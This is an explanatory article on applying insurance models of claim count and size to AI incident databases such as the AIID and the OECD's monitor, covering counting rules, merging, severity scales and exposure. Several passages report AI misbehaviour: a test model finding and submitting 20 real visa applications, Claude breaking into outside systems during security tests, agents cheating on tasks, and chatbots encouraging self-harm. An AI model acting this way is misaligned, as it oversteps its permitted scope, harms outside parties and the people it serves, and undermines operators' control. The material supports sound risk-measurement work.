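# Insurance models of claim count and claim size, and their use in auditing AI incident databases

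## How insurers model total losses and what AI incident databases record

The collective risk model is the standard actuarial model of an insurer's total loss over a period. It treats the total as the sum of a random number of claims, each of random size. Actuaries call the number of claims the frequency and the size of each claim the severity. They use the model to set premiums, reserve money for claims and decide how much capital an insurer needs.

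Like insurance claims, harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can be studied by asking how often incidents occur and how severe each one is. An incident here is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm, whether or not anyone records it. Public databases hold thousands of reports of such events, most of them from the news. No published study appears to have fitted a joint model of count and size to one of these databases. Applying insurance methods to them is therefore an extrapolation, and how well they work depends on how closely an incident database resembles an insurer's records.

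### The collective risk model

The model describes one unit at a time, where a unit is whatever the insurer observes repeatedly, usually one policy for one year. Let N be the number of claims on the policy in that year, and let X1, X2 and so on be their sizes. The total loss is

S = X1 + X2 + ... + XN

with S = 0 in a year without claims. Shi and Zhao (2019), in *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims*, list the assumptions behind the usual version. The sizes have no influence on the count. Given the count, the sizes are independent of one another. They also follow the same distribution whatever the count is, so a claim on a policy with five claims is on average no larger or smaller than a claim on a policy with one. Shi and Zhao's own property-insurance data break that last assumption, which standard practice makes because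 it keeps the mathematics tractable.

A handful of distributions do most of the work.

| Distribution | Describes | In a line |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | count | Claims arrive independently at a steady average rate; the variance equals the mean. |
| Negative binomial | count | The claim rate differs from policy to policy; the variance exceeds the mean. |
| Gamma | size | Sizes are positive and skewed to the right, and very large claims are rare. |
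| Lognormal | size | The logarithm of the size follows a bell curve; very large claims are more common than under a gamma. |
| Pareto | size | The tail is heavy: each doubling of a large threshold cuts the chance of exceeding it by the same factor. |

Insurers use the negative binomial distribution for claim counts because policyholders differ in risk. A careful driver and a careless one may each have Poisson claim counts, but at different rates. A portfolio that includes both kinds of driver has more policies with no claims, and more with several, than a single Poisson distribution with the same mean would give. If the rates follow a gamma distribution across policies, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution.

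The mean and variance of S come from fixing the count first and then letting it vary. With exactly n claims, S is a sum of n independent sizes, so its mean is n × E[X] and its variance is n × Var(X). Averaging the mean over all possible counts gives

E[S] = E[N] × E[X].

The variance has two sources. Even at a fixed count the sizes are uncertain, which contributes E[N] × Var(X) on average. The count is uncertain too, and every extra claim moves the expected total by E[X], which contributes Var(N) × E[X]². Together:

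Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]².

Suppose a motor policy has Poisson claims at a rate of 0.1 a year, and claims average $3,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000. The expected total loss is 0.1 × 3,000 = $300 a year. The variance is 0.1 × 4,000² + 0.1 × 3,000² = 2,500,000, so the standard deviation is about $1,580, more than five times the mean. The chance of a year without any claim is about 90%. Across 10,000 independent policies, the expected total is $3 million and the standard deviation is about $158,000, or 5% of the expected total, which is predictable enough for an insurer to plan. If drivers differ enough to raise the variance of the claim count from 0.1 to 0.15, the mean stays at $300 but the standard deviation per policy rises to about $1,720.

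Both formulas work only when the means and variances in them are finite. In a Pareto distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds a given size falls as a power of that size, and this power is called the tail exponent. When the exponent is 2 or less, Var(X) is infinite, and when it is 1 or less, E[X] is infinite too. The average of a sample of claims can still be calculated in these cases, but it does not stabilize in the usual way as more claims are added.

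### Why insurers separate count from size

An insurer could model the total, S, directly. When claim counts are Poisson and claim sizes are gamma, S follows a Tweedie distribution, which has a positive probability at zero and a smooth curve above it. Shi and Zhao note that researchers have fitted this distribution to property-insurance losses. However, the total alone doesn't show whether the number of claims or their size has changed.

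Another policy that produces 0.01 claims a year, averaging $30,000 with a standard deviation of $40,000, has the same expected annual loss as the motor policy, $300. The standard deviation of its annual loss is $5,000, about three times as large, so the insurer needs more capital to carry a book of such policies. Claim count and claim size also call for different remedies because they have different causes. Mileage, weather and night driving mostly affect how many accidents happen, while repair prices, medical costs and court awards affect how much each one costs. A single change can even move count and size in opposite directions. Parking sensors, for example, may prevent minor collisions but make a bumper more expensive to replace.

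There is also a purely statistical reason. Under the independence assumptions, the probability of a policy's whole record is a product:

P(N = n) × f(x1) × f(x2) × ... × f(xn)

where f is the density of the size distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which one part contains only the parameters of the count model and the other only those of the size model. An actuary can fit each part on its own, with its own explanatory variables, and lose nothing. The count model draws on every policy, including those with no claims. The size model draws only on the claims. From 10,000 policies with 1,000 claims between them, the first has 10,000 observations and the second 1,000.

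Shi and Zhao note that banks use the same sum to set capital against operational losses, and that health economists use it to model a patient's doctor visits over several spells of illness. Like insurers, both have a record of who was under observation and what happened to them.

### Two databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modelled on aviation's shared accident records, which have helped make flying safer. Anyone can submit a report through a public web form, and editors review it before adding it. Each numbered entry collects the reports on one event, or sometimes on a group of related events. The database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident, when Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded it on 10 March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

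The AIID's coverage depends heavily on what a relatively small group of people read and submit. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, or 84%, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most contributors submit articles they come across while reading, though some run keyword alerts or search in other languages. Richards and colleagues found that a handful had submitted hundreds of reports each while most had submitted one, and that the most active were current or former editors.

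The other large database belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process, here in the version current in 2025:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same happening into "events". AIM retrieves the events with AI-related tags, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
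2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the remainder into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where harm could plausibly follow, and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Software finds the ten existing AIM summaries closest to the new one, and a language model decides whether any of them describes a similar event that belongs in the same entry.

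AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that anything published later will probably be recorded as a separate event. News coverage of an incident can continue for months or years, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the window splits single incidents across several entries. Duplicates also appear within the four days. On 4 December 2026, AIM listed two entries, under different titles, for the same fall in Bitcoin's price to below $50,000, which the coverage attributed to fears that AI would break Bitcoin's cryptography.

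In spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held 14,530 entries, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both databases have grown since. AIM listed about 18,935 entries when its newest were from 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of roughly 29 a day.

The latest figures for the AI Incident Database (AIID) are entry numbers. In September 2026 its home page showed Incident 1697, but the database may contain fewer than 1,697 entries because numbers can fall out of use, for instance if editors merge two records. Adding the new numbers since spring to the count of 1,460 suggests between 1,600 and 1,700 entries. The numbers also do not follow the order of events. Incident 1690, which appeared on the home page that same month, concerns a Kansas police lieutenant whose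 arrest made the local news in October 2022.

The rate at which the database adds incident numbers is just as hard to interpret. Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's periodic reviews, counted 108 new incident numbers for November 2025 to January 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup* (February 2026) and 148 for May to July in the August 2026 edition, an increase of 37%. Atherton cautions against reading such batches as measures of how often harm occurred. At least fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, because manipulated videos around an election there led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier coverage. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the AIID by year, also notes that the figures for a year keep changing after it has ended.

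The AIID added 148 incident numbers in three months, or fewer than two a day, while AIM added 29 entries a day, nearly twenty times as many. That ratio overstates the difference in harm found, because more than a third of AIM's entries in spring 2026 were hazards, and AIM also picks up duplicates, trend stories and general warnings. The OECD labels AIM a monitor of "media discourse", and its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data to track how the share of coverage shifts among 14 themes.

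### Where an incident database differs from an insurer's books

An insurer has a list of all its policies, showing how long each has run and which produced no claim. It needs the claim-free policies to estimate claim frequency. In the motor example, about 9,050 of the 10,000 policies have no claim in a given year, and the other 950 or so produce the 1,000 claims. Dividing 1,000 by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 0.1. If the insurer lost its records of the claim-free policies, it would divide 1,000 by 950 and get 1.05, which is about ten times too high. An analyst could work back to 0.1, since under a Poisson distribution with rate λ the mean count among policies with at least one claim is λ / (1 − e^−λ), but that estimate would depend entirely on the counts being Poisson.

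The AI incident databases AIID and AIM do not list the hospitals, car fleets or chatbot operators that used AI for a year without a reported incident. They also do not measure exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count therefore combines the willingness to report, the scale of deployment and the rate of harm per use. If the number of entries doubles, any one of these could have doubled.

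The record of incidents that did happen is also incomplete. Policyholders report accidents to get paid, but nobody is paid for filling in the AIID's web form. According to Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, the news outlet Axios reported in September 2026 that there had been tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most of these incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Atherton's grouping for May to July lists 11 incident numbers under agentic systems and cybersecurity. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is loose because many of the events in the Axios figure may not meet the AIID's definition of an incident.

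Size is also hard to measure in an incident database. An insurer has the amount it paid on each claim, whereas the database has a description that someone must later turn into a measure of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, for example, uses a language model to rate every AIID incident on a five-level scale in each of 13 categories of harm, but these ratings cannot be added up into a total loss as dollar amounts can. Entries also vary widely in scope, though each counts as one incident. In early December 2026, one AIM entry covered AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to R$57.8 billion a year. Another concerned an 81-year-old man in Taiwan whose bank stopped a romance scam before any money left his account.

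Insurers have gaps in their records as well. Many contracts include a deductible, the amount of loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything, and the insurer may never learn of accidents that fall below it. Shi and Zhao show how to fit claim counts and sizes despite these gaps. Their correction requires that the deductible be known, which it is from the contract, and that it not change the underlying pattern of accidents. The threshold for entry into an incident database depends instead on what journalists cover and what a few contributors and editors look for, and it can change within a single quarter, as it did for Kosovo.

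## Counting incidents, measuring harm and measuring exposure

To apply the collective risk model to AI incidents, an analyst needs three quantities for each unit and period: the number of incidents, the size of each one, and the exposure. For a motor insurer, the policy wording defines a claim, the payment gives its size, and the length of cover gives the exposure. With AI incidents, the analyst has to choose each definition, and the choice can change the result by a factor of ten or even a thousand.

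### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts an event as an incident if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harming people, property or the environment, or in nearly doing so. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm is an event that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. For example, a robot behaving dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually does not.

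The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses "incident" only for events where harm occurred, so the dangerous robot is an incident in the AIID but a hazard in AIM. Adding AIM's hazards to its incidents does not make the two databases comparable, because hazards also include risks that never came close to causing harm. The OECD's definition of an incident also covers "an event, circumstance or series of events", so a single crash and a year of similar crashes can each be one incident.

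Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, wrote that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at six entries in a third database, AIAAIC, which collects controversies as well as incidents. They concluded that three might not qualify as incidents, depending on the definition. One of the three was about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-generated introductions.

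People can agree on what happened and still disagree on how many incidents it was. In 2026 Anthropic gave a model under test a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model sent 20 incomplete visa applications. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that one arrived in May and 19 in August, and that the department processed none of them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) refers to the whole affair as "an Anthropic incident", in the singular.

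There are at least four defensible ways to count it:

| Counting rule | May | August | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application is an incident | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Every month with an application is an incident | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The series is one incident, dated to its first event | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only events that harmed someone count | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is closest to the AIID's rules. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every transaction in a campaign, and to date a bounded series to its earliest identifiable event. Monthly counts would then leave this case out of August, although 19 of the 20 applications arrived that month. The case may not qualify for the AIID, however. The guide normally excludes model errors that stay inside testing. These applications went outside it, but an editor would still have to identify a harm or near harm. Anthropic's *Investigating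 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal. Those cases include the submission of a sensitive form on a real website.

US federal guidance published in October 2026 instead defines a control incident by what the AI agent does, according to Hoefer. The agent must take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not outsiders are harmed. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, but that doesn't settle whether to count them as one incident or twenty.

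### What merging and splitting do to the data

Suppose 100 harms of size 1 occur in a month. If editors enter them separately, the count N is 100, the average size is 1 and the total loss S is 100. If they enter them as one incident, N is 1, the average size is 100 and S is still 100.

More generally, let M be the number of separate harms, μ their average size and g the number that editors put into each entry. Then

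N = M / g

average recorded size = g × μ

S = N × average recorded size = M × μ.

The grouping factor g cancels out of the total only if the merged harms belong to the same unit and period. They do not when an entry dated in May covers a series of harms that ran from May to August. Merging also distorts the distribution of sizes. A single entry of size 100 looks like evidence of rare, very large losses even if no individual harm was larger than 1.

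If g varies from month to month, it can create a relationship between count and size that does not exist in the world. Take two months with the same number of harms. The month with more merging has fewer and larger entries, so differences in editing alone produce negative count-size dependence. When editors merge more because a month is busy, the result depends on how much more they merge. In this example every harm has size 1, so the true dependence is zero:

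| Month | Harms | Harms per entry | Entries | Average recorded size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Busy, light merging | 100 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| Busy, heavy merging | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Entries are larger in the busy month than in the quiet one under both heavy and light merging. Heavy merging leaves the busy month with fewer entries, so the number of entries and their size are negatively dependent. Light merging leaves it with more entries, so the dependence is positive. The dependence becomes negative only if g grows faster than the number of harms.

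An analyst has to estimate g by reading the incident descriptions. Agarwal and Nene compared the data fields of the AIID and AIAAIC, and neither database had one for the number of harms an entry covers. Two AIID practices make the estimate harder. First, editors can file a repeat of an incident as a "variant", a distinct event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm, instead of opening a new incident. The AIID introduced this category because some machine-learning systems produce a large number of incidents. Second, Atherton and McGregor allow a campaign and one of the events within it to have separate entries if both are useful for retrieval, so an analyst who adds up sizes across the database would count that event's harm twice. Editors are supposed to link such entries as related incidents, so an analyst can look for them.

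AIM has the opposite problem, because articles published after its four-day window tend to become new entries. A later article usually describes the whole incident again, and the OECD's language model rates severity separately for each event, from three of its articles. An incident split into k entries is therefore counted k times at its full harm, which makes its contribution to S k times too large. If the harm were instead divided among the entries, N would still rise from 1 to k, but the average would fall to 1/k of the true size and S would not change.

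Large incidents are probably split into the most entries, since the press covers them for longer. If nine incidents have size 1 and one has size 91, the total is 100 and the average is 10. If the large one produces five entries, the database has 14 entries, with a total of 464 and an average of about 33. Months with a large incident would then have more entries and a larger average size, so the four-day window alone would create positive dependence between count and size.

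AIM also rates an incident's severity when the incident enters the database. Under the method the OECD described in 2025, it does not update the rating if an injured person later dies or a company revises its losses upwards. Insurers keep updating their estimate of a claim until they close the file.

### Harm on an ordered scale

Measuring the size of a harm requires a scale as well as a boundary. Agarwal and Nene found it difficult to judge severity from the information in either the AIID or AIAAIC. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT tries to fill this gap for the AIID by publishing the five-level ratings described earlier, which run from negligible to catastrophic. Its 13 categories include physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm. MIT says that these ratings, which a language model produces, match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each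 other, but the article supporting this had not yet appeared.

An earlier version of the MIT tracker had ten categories and let users filter for "severe or catastrophic" harm by selecting scores of at least 4. The scores rank severe harm above moderate harm but don't measure how many times worse it is, so adding them up would be misleading. The lowest score, 1, includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so 10,000 such incidents would have the same total as 2,000 catastrophes scored 5.

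The choice of labels can even reverse the relationship between count and size. Suppose one month has two incidents and another has four:

| Month | Levels of its incidents | Average with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average with labels 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 3 | 100 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.75 | about 251 |

Both sets of labels preserve the order of the levels, but incidents in the busier month are less severe on average under the first set and more severe under the second. Because the data are the same in both cases, an average of MIT's levels cannot establish even the sign of the dependence between count and size.

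An analyst can still use the order of the levels alone. The simplest method is to count the incidents in one category at each level, or at or above a given level, and follow each count over time. Another is to pair each incident from one month with each incident from another and compare their levels. Months A and B give eight pairs. The incident from the busier month has the higher level in two and the lower level in six, whatever labels the analyst uses. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation, is based on this kind of comparison. An analyst can also fit an ordered regression, which models the chance that an incident reaches at least a given level and can include the month's count as an explanatory variable. None of these methods produces a total loss.

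One incident can cause several kinds of harm, so adding up the counts for the 13 categories counts some incidents more than once. Counting each incident once, at its highest level in any category, avoids this. But adding three categories can raise an incident's highest level and can never lower it, so a series should use one version of the scale throughout. Rating errors matter most at the highest severity levels, where there are few incidents. If there were 32 severe incidents and the model wrongly rated 1% of 1,600 lower-level incidents as "severe", the 16 false cases would make the count 50% too high.

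Some harms have a natural unit, such as dollars, deaths or people affected, and harms measured in the same unit can be added. Mengesha and colleagues take this approach, using software in which a language model finds the entries that match a precisely worded question and estimates a range for the number of harms in each.

### Exposure, and the case of chatbots and self-harm

Insurers build exposure directly into the count model. If e is the exposure and λ the rate of incidents per unit of exposure, then

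E[N] = λ × e.

A policy in force for six months has half the exposure of one in force for a year. A count of entries in an incident database also depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that an incident becomes an entry.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure harm and exposure separately for one kind of case, in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm when a user in the United States sought support for them. Harm was the number of such conversations per year, and exposure was the number of all conversations in which users sought that support. They compared 2024 with 2025, first in the two incident databases and then with estimates from other sources.

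| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID: individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| AIID: estimated number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10-fold |
| AIM: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
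| Estimated exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |

Of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025, six concern individual people, three report safety tests of chatbots, and three are composites that describe a general pattern. Two of the composites account for almost the entire jump in the number of harms. One covers an assessment of chatbot personas on several platforms, and the other covers a statement by OpenAI on how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's figure is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, because it counts people who raised the subject, whatever the chatbot replied.

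These two entries illustrate the effect of merging. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the average size rose from 1 to between about 830 and 9,200. The two composites would dominate a size model. In AIM, the inflation is in the count. Its 77 matches for 2025 fell to three individual cases when Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates.

Individual cases tripled in both databases, but the counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. The AIID's count rose from two to six in 2025. If the true rate had been the same in both years, an increase at least that large among eight cases would still have occurred about one time in seven. Nor do the databases independently confirm each other, since they draw on many of the same news stories.

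The estimates in the last two rows of the table rest on several assumptions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to every major chatbot and to all 24 months. They estimated that weekly chatbot users in the United States grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The estimated number of relevant conversations therefore rose from about 51,000 a week to about 365,000.

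They then used OpenAI's evaluations of its models to estimate that the reply was harmful 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They multiplied these shares by exposure to get the number of harmful conversations. Harm per unit of exposure fell from 60% (2.4/4) to 33% (4/12), about 0.55 times its earlier level. The paper prints this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, but correctly gives its value as 0.55.

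So harmful conversations increased while each conversation became safer on average. A count of entries alone would have suggested that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The fall in harm per conversation is the less certain of the two results, because it depends entirely on OpenAI's evaluations of its own models. A constant error in the 0.15% figure would not affect it, because harm is a fixed share of exposure in each month and both would change by the same factor. But the evaluations used challenging conversations, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. Mengesha and colleagues point out that OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, which makes any such difference more important.

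To reflect the uncertainty, they drew many random values for harm and exposure for each year. In 58.6% of the draws, exposure rose and harm per conversation fell. In 9.8% both rose, and the remaining 31.6% were too close to call. They drew the harm and exposure values independently, even though they had calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would move both in the same direction, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

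A developer can measure exposure better from its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three cases of Claude breaking into real outside systems, and a fourth was later found in transcripts it had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case of similar severity. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, even though it includes one more incident.

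An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The smaller number is the better measure of exposure, because a model without internet access has no opportunity to break into outside systems. Public incident databases provide neither denominator.

Exposure is hardest to measure when people deliberately misuse AI, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify it for voice-clone fraud only by using the whole population at risk as the denominator, instead of the people scammers tried to deceive. If scammers made twice as many calls with the same success rate, the measured risk would double, even though each call was no more dangerous.

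## What independence between count and size means, and what happens when it fails

Shi and Zhao list three independence assumptions for the collective risk model. These assumptions fail for different reasons, and the resulting error in the variance of the total loss can be trivial or very large.

### The three assumptions

One assumption is that the count does not depend on the sizes. It fails if companies withdraw an AI system after its first serious incident. Suppose every incident has size 1 or size 10, with equal probability, and a company withdraws its system after the first incident of size 10. All earlier incidents have size 1, so the total S is always the number of incidents plus 9. The number of incidents has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so S has a mean of 11 and a variance of 2. An analyst who assumed independence would get the mean right, 2 × 5.5 = 11, but would calculate a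 variance of 2 × 20.25 + 2 × 5.5² = 101. This is too high because the formula allows for companies with several large incidents, and here no company has more than one.

Another assumption is that, given the count, the sizes within one unit are independent of each other. They are not if something about the unit, such as the value of the data its AI system can delete, makes all its incidents large or all of them small. Sarabia, Gómez-Déniz and colleagues (2015), in *Risks aggregation in multivariate dependent Pareto distributions*, give the variance for sizes that are correlated with each other but independent of the count. It is the usual formula with one more term:

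Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]² + E[N(N − 1)] × Cov(Xi, Xj)

where Cov(Xi, Xj) is the covariance between any two sizes in the same unit. The extra term depends on the number of pairs of claims, so it hardly matters when units rarely have more than one. Take the motor policy from earlier, with 0.1 claims a year and a standard deviation of $4,000 per claim, and let two claims on the same policy have a correlation of 0.3. The covariance is 4.8 million, but E[N(N − 1)] is only 0.01 for this Poisson count, so the variance rises by 48,000, or about 2%. For a unit with ten such claims a year, E[N(N − 1)] is 100, and the variance rises from 250 million to 730 million. A large AI deployer with many incidents would be closer to the second case.

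The remaining assumption is that the sizes follow the same distribution whatever the count is. People usually mean this assumption when they discuss count-size dependence. It overlaps with the assumption that the count does not depend on the sizes, because statistical dependence has no direction. If units with many incidents tend to have large ones, a table of counts and sizes cannot show whether large incidents lead to more incidents or busy units have worse ones.

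The order of the incidents can help, as in the withdrawal example, where the last incident is always the large one. Models of dependent claims often don't use this information. For example, *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models* (Blier-Wong, 2026) assumes that the order of a policy's claims carries no information about their sizes.

### Individual sizes and the average size

Many insurance studies relate the count to the average size of a unit's claims instead of to each individual size. *On Copula-based Collective Risk Models* (Oh, Ahn and Lee, 2019) shows with an example that the average can depend on the count N even when the individual sizes are independent of it. The average of n independent sizes has a variance of Var(X) / n, so it varies less as n grows. On the motor policy, the average claim has a standard deviation of $4,000 among policies with one claim and $2,000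 among policies with four, but its mean is $3,000 in both groups. The count and the average are therefore uncorrelated but still dependent.

Ranking AI deployers by the average harm of their incidents can be misleading because averages over fewer incidents vary more. Suppose one incident in ten has size 100 and the rest have size 1. A deployer with one incident has a 10% chance of an average of 100, while a deployer with three incidents has a 0.1% chance. Deployers with one incident would fill most of the top places even if all deployers were equally dangerous. A general test for dependence between the count and the average would also detect this pattern, although the size of an incident does not depend on the count.

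The average also doesn't show how a total is made up. Two incidents of size 10 have the same average size as one of size 1 and one of size 19. Blier-Wong notes that a model of the average can adequately estimate the mean of S but not its full distribution.

A unit with no incidents has no average incident size, and treating that average as zero creates a spurious correlation between count and size. Garrido, Genest and Schulz (2015) show this in *Generalized linear models for dependent frequency and severity of insurance claims*, using 799,877 observations from a Canadian car insurer, nearly 98% of them without a claim. The correlation between claim count and average claim size was 0.68 when the missing averages were set to zero, but −0.02 among observations with at least one claim.

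### An example with two kinds of deployer

Suppose half of all AI deployers average one incident a year, always of size 10, and the other half average three, always of size 2. Counts are Poisson in both groups, and within each group count and size are independent because the size never changes.

Across all deployers, claim count and claim size are not independent. Among deployers with exactly one incident in a year, 71% are of the kind with large incidents, so the average size is 7.7. The average falls to 5.6 among deployers with two incidents, 3.7 among those with three and 2.7 among those with four. The sizes of one deployer's incidents also depend on each other, because a deployer whose first incident has size 10 will never have one of size 2.

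The true variance of S is 60, the sum of two parts. The first is the average of the variances for the two kinds of deployer. For the first kind, S is 10 times a Poisson count with variance 1, so its variance is 10² × 1 = 100. For the second kind, it is 2² × 3 = 12, so the average is 56. The second part is the variance between the expected totals, which are 10 and 6. Each is 2 away from the overall mean of 8, so this part is 2² = 4.

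An analyst who doesn't know that there are two kinds would fit one distribution to all the counts and another to all the sizes. The counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 3, of which 2 comes from the Poisson variation and 1 from the difference in rates. A quarter of all incidents have size 10 and three quarters have size 2, so the pooled sizes have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. The independence formula then gives

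Var(S) = 2 × 12 + 3 × 4² = 72,

which is 20% too high. The mean, 2 × 4 = 8, is correct.

If the sizes are swapped, so that deployers with one incident have size 2 and deployers with three have size 10, the error is larger and in the opposite direction. The independence model gives a variance of 216, but the true variance is 348.

The error in the variance comes entirely from the expected totals. The independence model uses the pooled average size for every incident, as if deployers differed only in their rates. In the original example, this gives expected totals of 4 and 12 for the two kinds of deployer, when the real ones are 10 and 6. The rest of the variance, 56, is the same in the model as in reality.

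| Deployers (half of each kind) | True expected totals | Expected totals in the independence model | True variance | Variance in the independence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 incident of size 10, or 3 of size 2 | 10 and 6 | 4 and 12 | 60 | 72 |
| 1 incident of size 2, or 3 of size 10 | 2 and 30 | 8 and 24 | 348 | 216 |
| 1 incident of size 30, or 3 of size 2 | 30 and 6 | 9 and 27 | 600 | 537 |

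Negative dependence usually makes the independence model overstate the spread, because larger sizes offset lower counts and bring the expected totals closer together. Positive dependence pushes the totals apart, so the model understates the spread. The last row of the table is an exception, because the sizes there differ so much that the expected totals are further apart than the rates alone would imply, even though count and size are negatively dependent.

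Simulations with more realistic distributions follow the usual pattern. Garrido and colleagues simulated 10,000 policy classes and varied the strength of dependence. The independence model generally overestimated the variance of the total loss when dependence was negative and underestimated it when dependence was positive. In Shi and Zhao's simulations, with Poisson counts and gamma sizes, positive dependence lengthened the tail of the total loss and negative dependence shortened it.

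Even weak dependence can have a large effect. In *Collective risk models with FGM dependence*, Blier-Wong, Cossette and Marceau (2023) modelled policies with 0.1 claims a year and a mean claim size of 2,000. They used a family of models in which the rank correlation between any two quantities cannot exceed one third. When claim count and size were independent, the total loss had a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 2,970. Negative dependence lowered these to about 80 and 930, and positive dependence raised them to about 320 and 4,100.

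The mean changes here, unlike in the example with two kinds of deployer, because the claim size of 2,000 is an average over the claims that every policy would produce, including policies that happened to have none. A pooled average includes only the claims that occurred, so it gives the correct mean total.

### Hidden differences between units

The two kinds of deployer illustrate the simplest cause of dependence, a hidden difference that affects both how often incidents happen and how large they are. Garrido and colleagues give two examples from insurance. Home insurance claims for flooding and sewer backup tend to be both frequent and large in badly affected neighborhoods, but drivers who make several collision claims in a year have typically been in minor accidents.

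Actuaries can represent such a difference with a shared random effect, an unobserved quantity that enters both the count model and the size model. *On a Multi-Year Microlevel Collective Risk Model* (2020) explains that count and size are independent once that quantity is fixed, and that they are dependent overall because it varies. If the analyst can observe the difference, fitting a separate model to each kind of unit removes the dependence it causes.

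Such differences are very plausible for AI. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the same action by an AI agent can be harmless when the agent works for an analyst with read-only access, costly at a software company and catastrophic in financial operations. Agents also differ in how often they misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These results suggest that deployers using different models could have very different incident rates, although cheating in a test is not itself an incident.

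The sign of the dependence is harder to predict. It will be negative if the companies with the most to lose choose the most reliable models and so have fewer but larger incidents. It will be positive if careless companies have more frequent and larger incidents because they choose unreliable models and also give them access to everything. Xu and colleagues note that no histories of settled claims for AI agents exist yet, so insurers cannot check which pattern holds.

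### Safeguards that work better on some sizes than others

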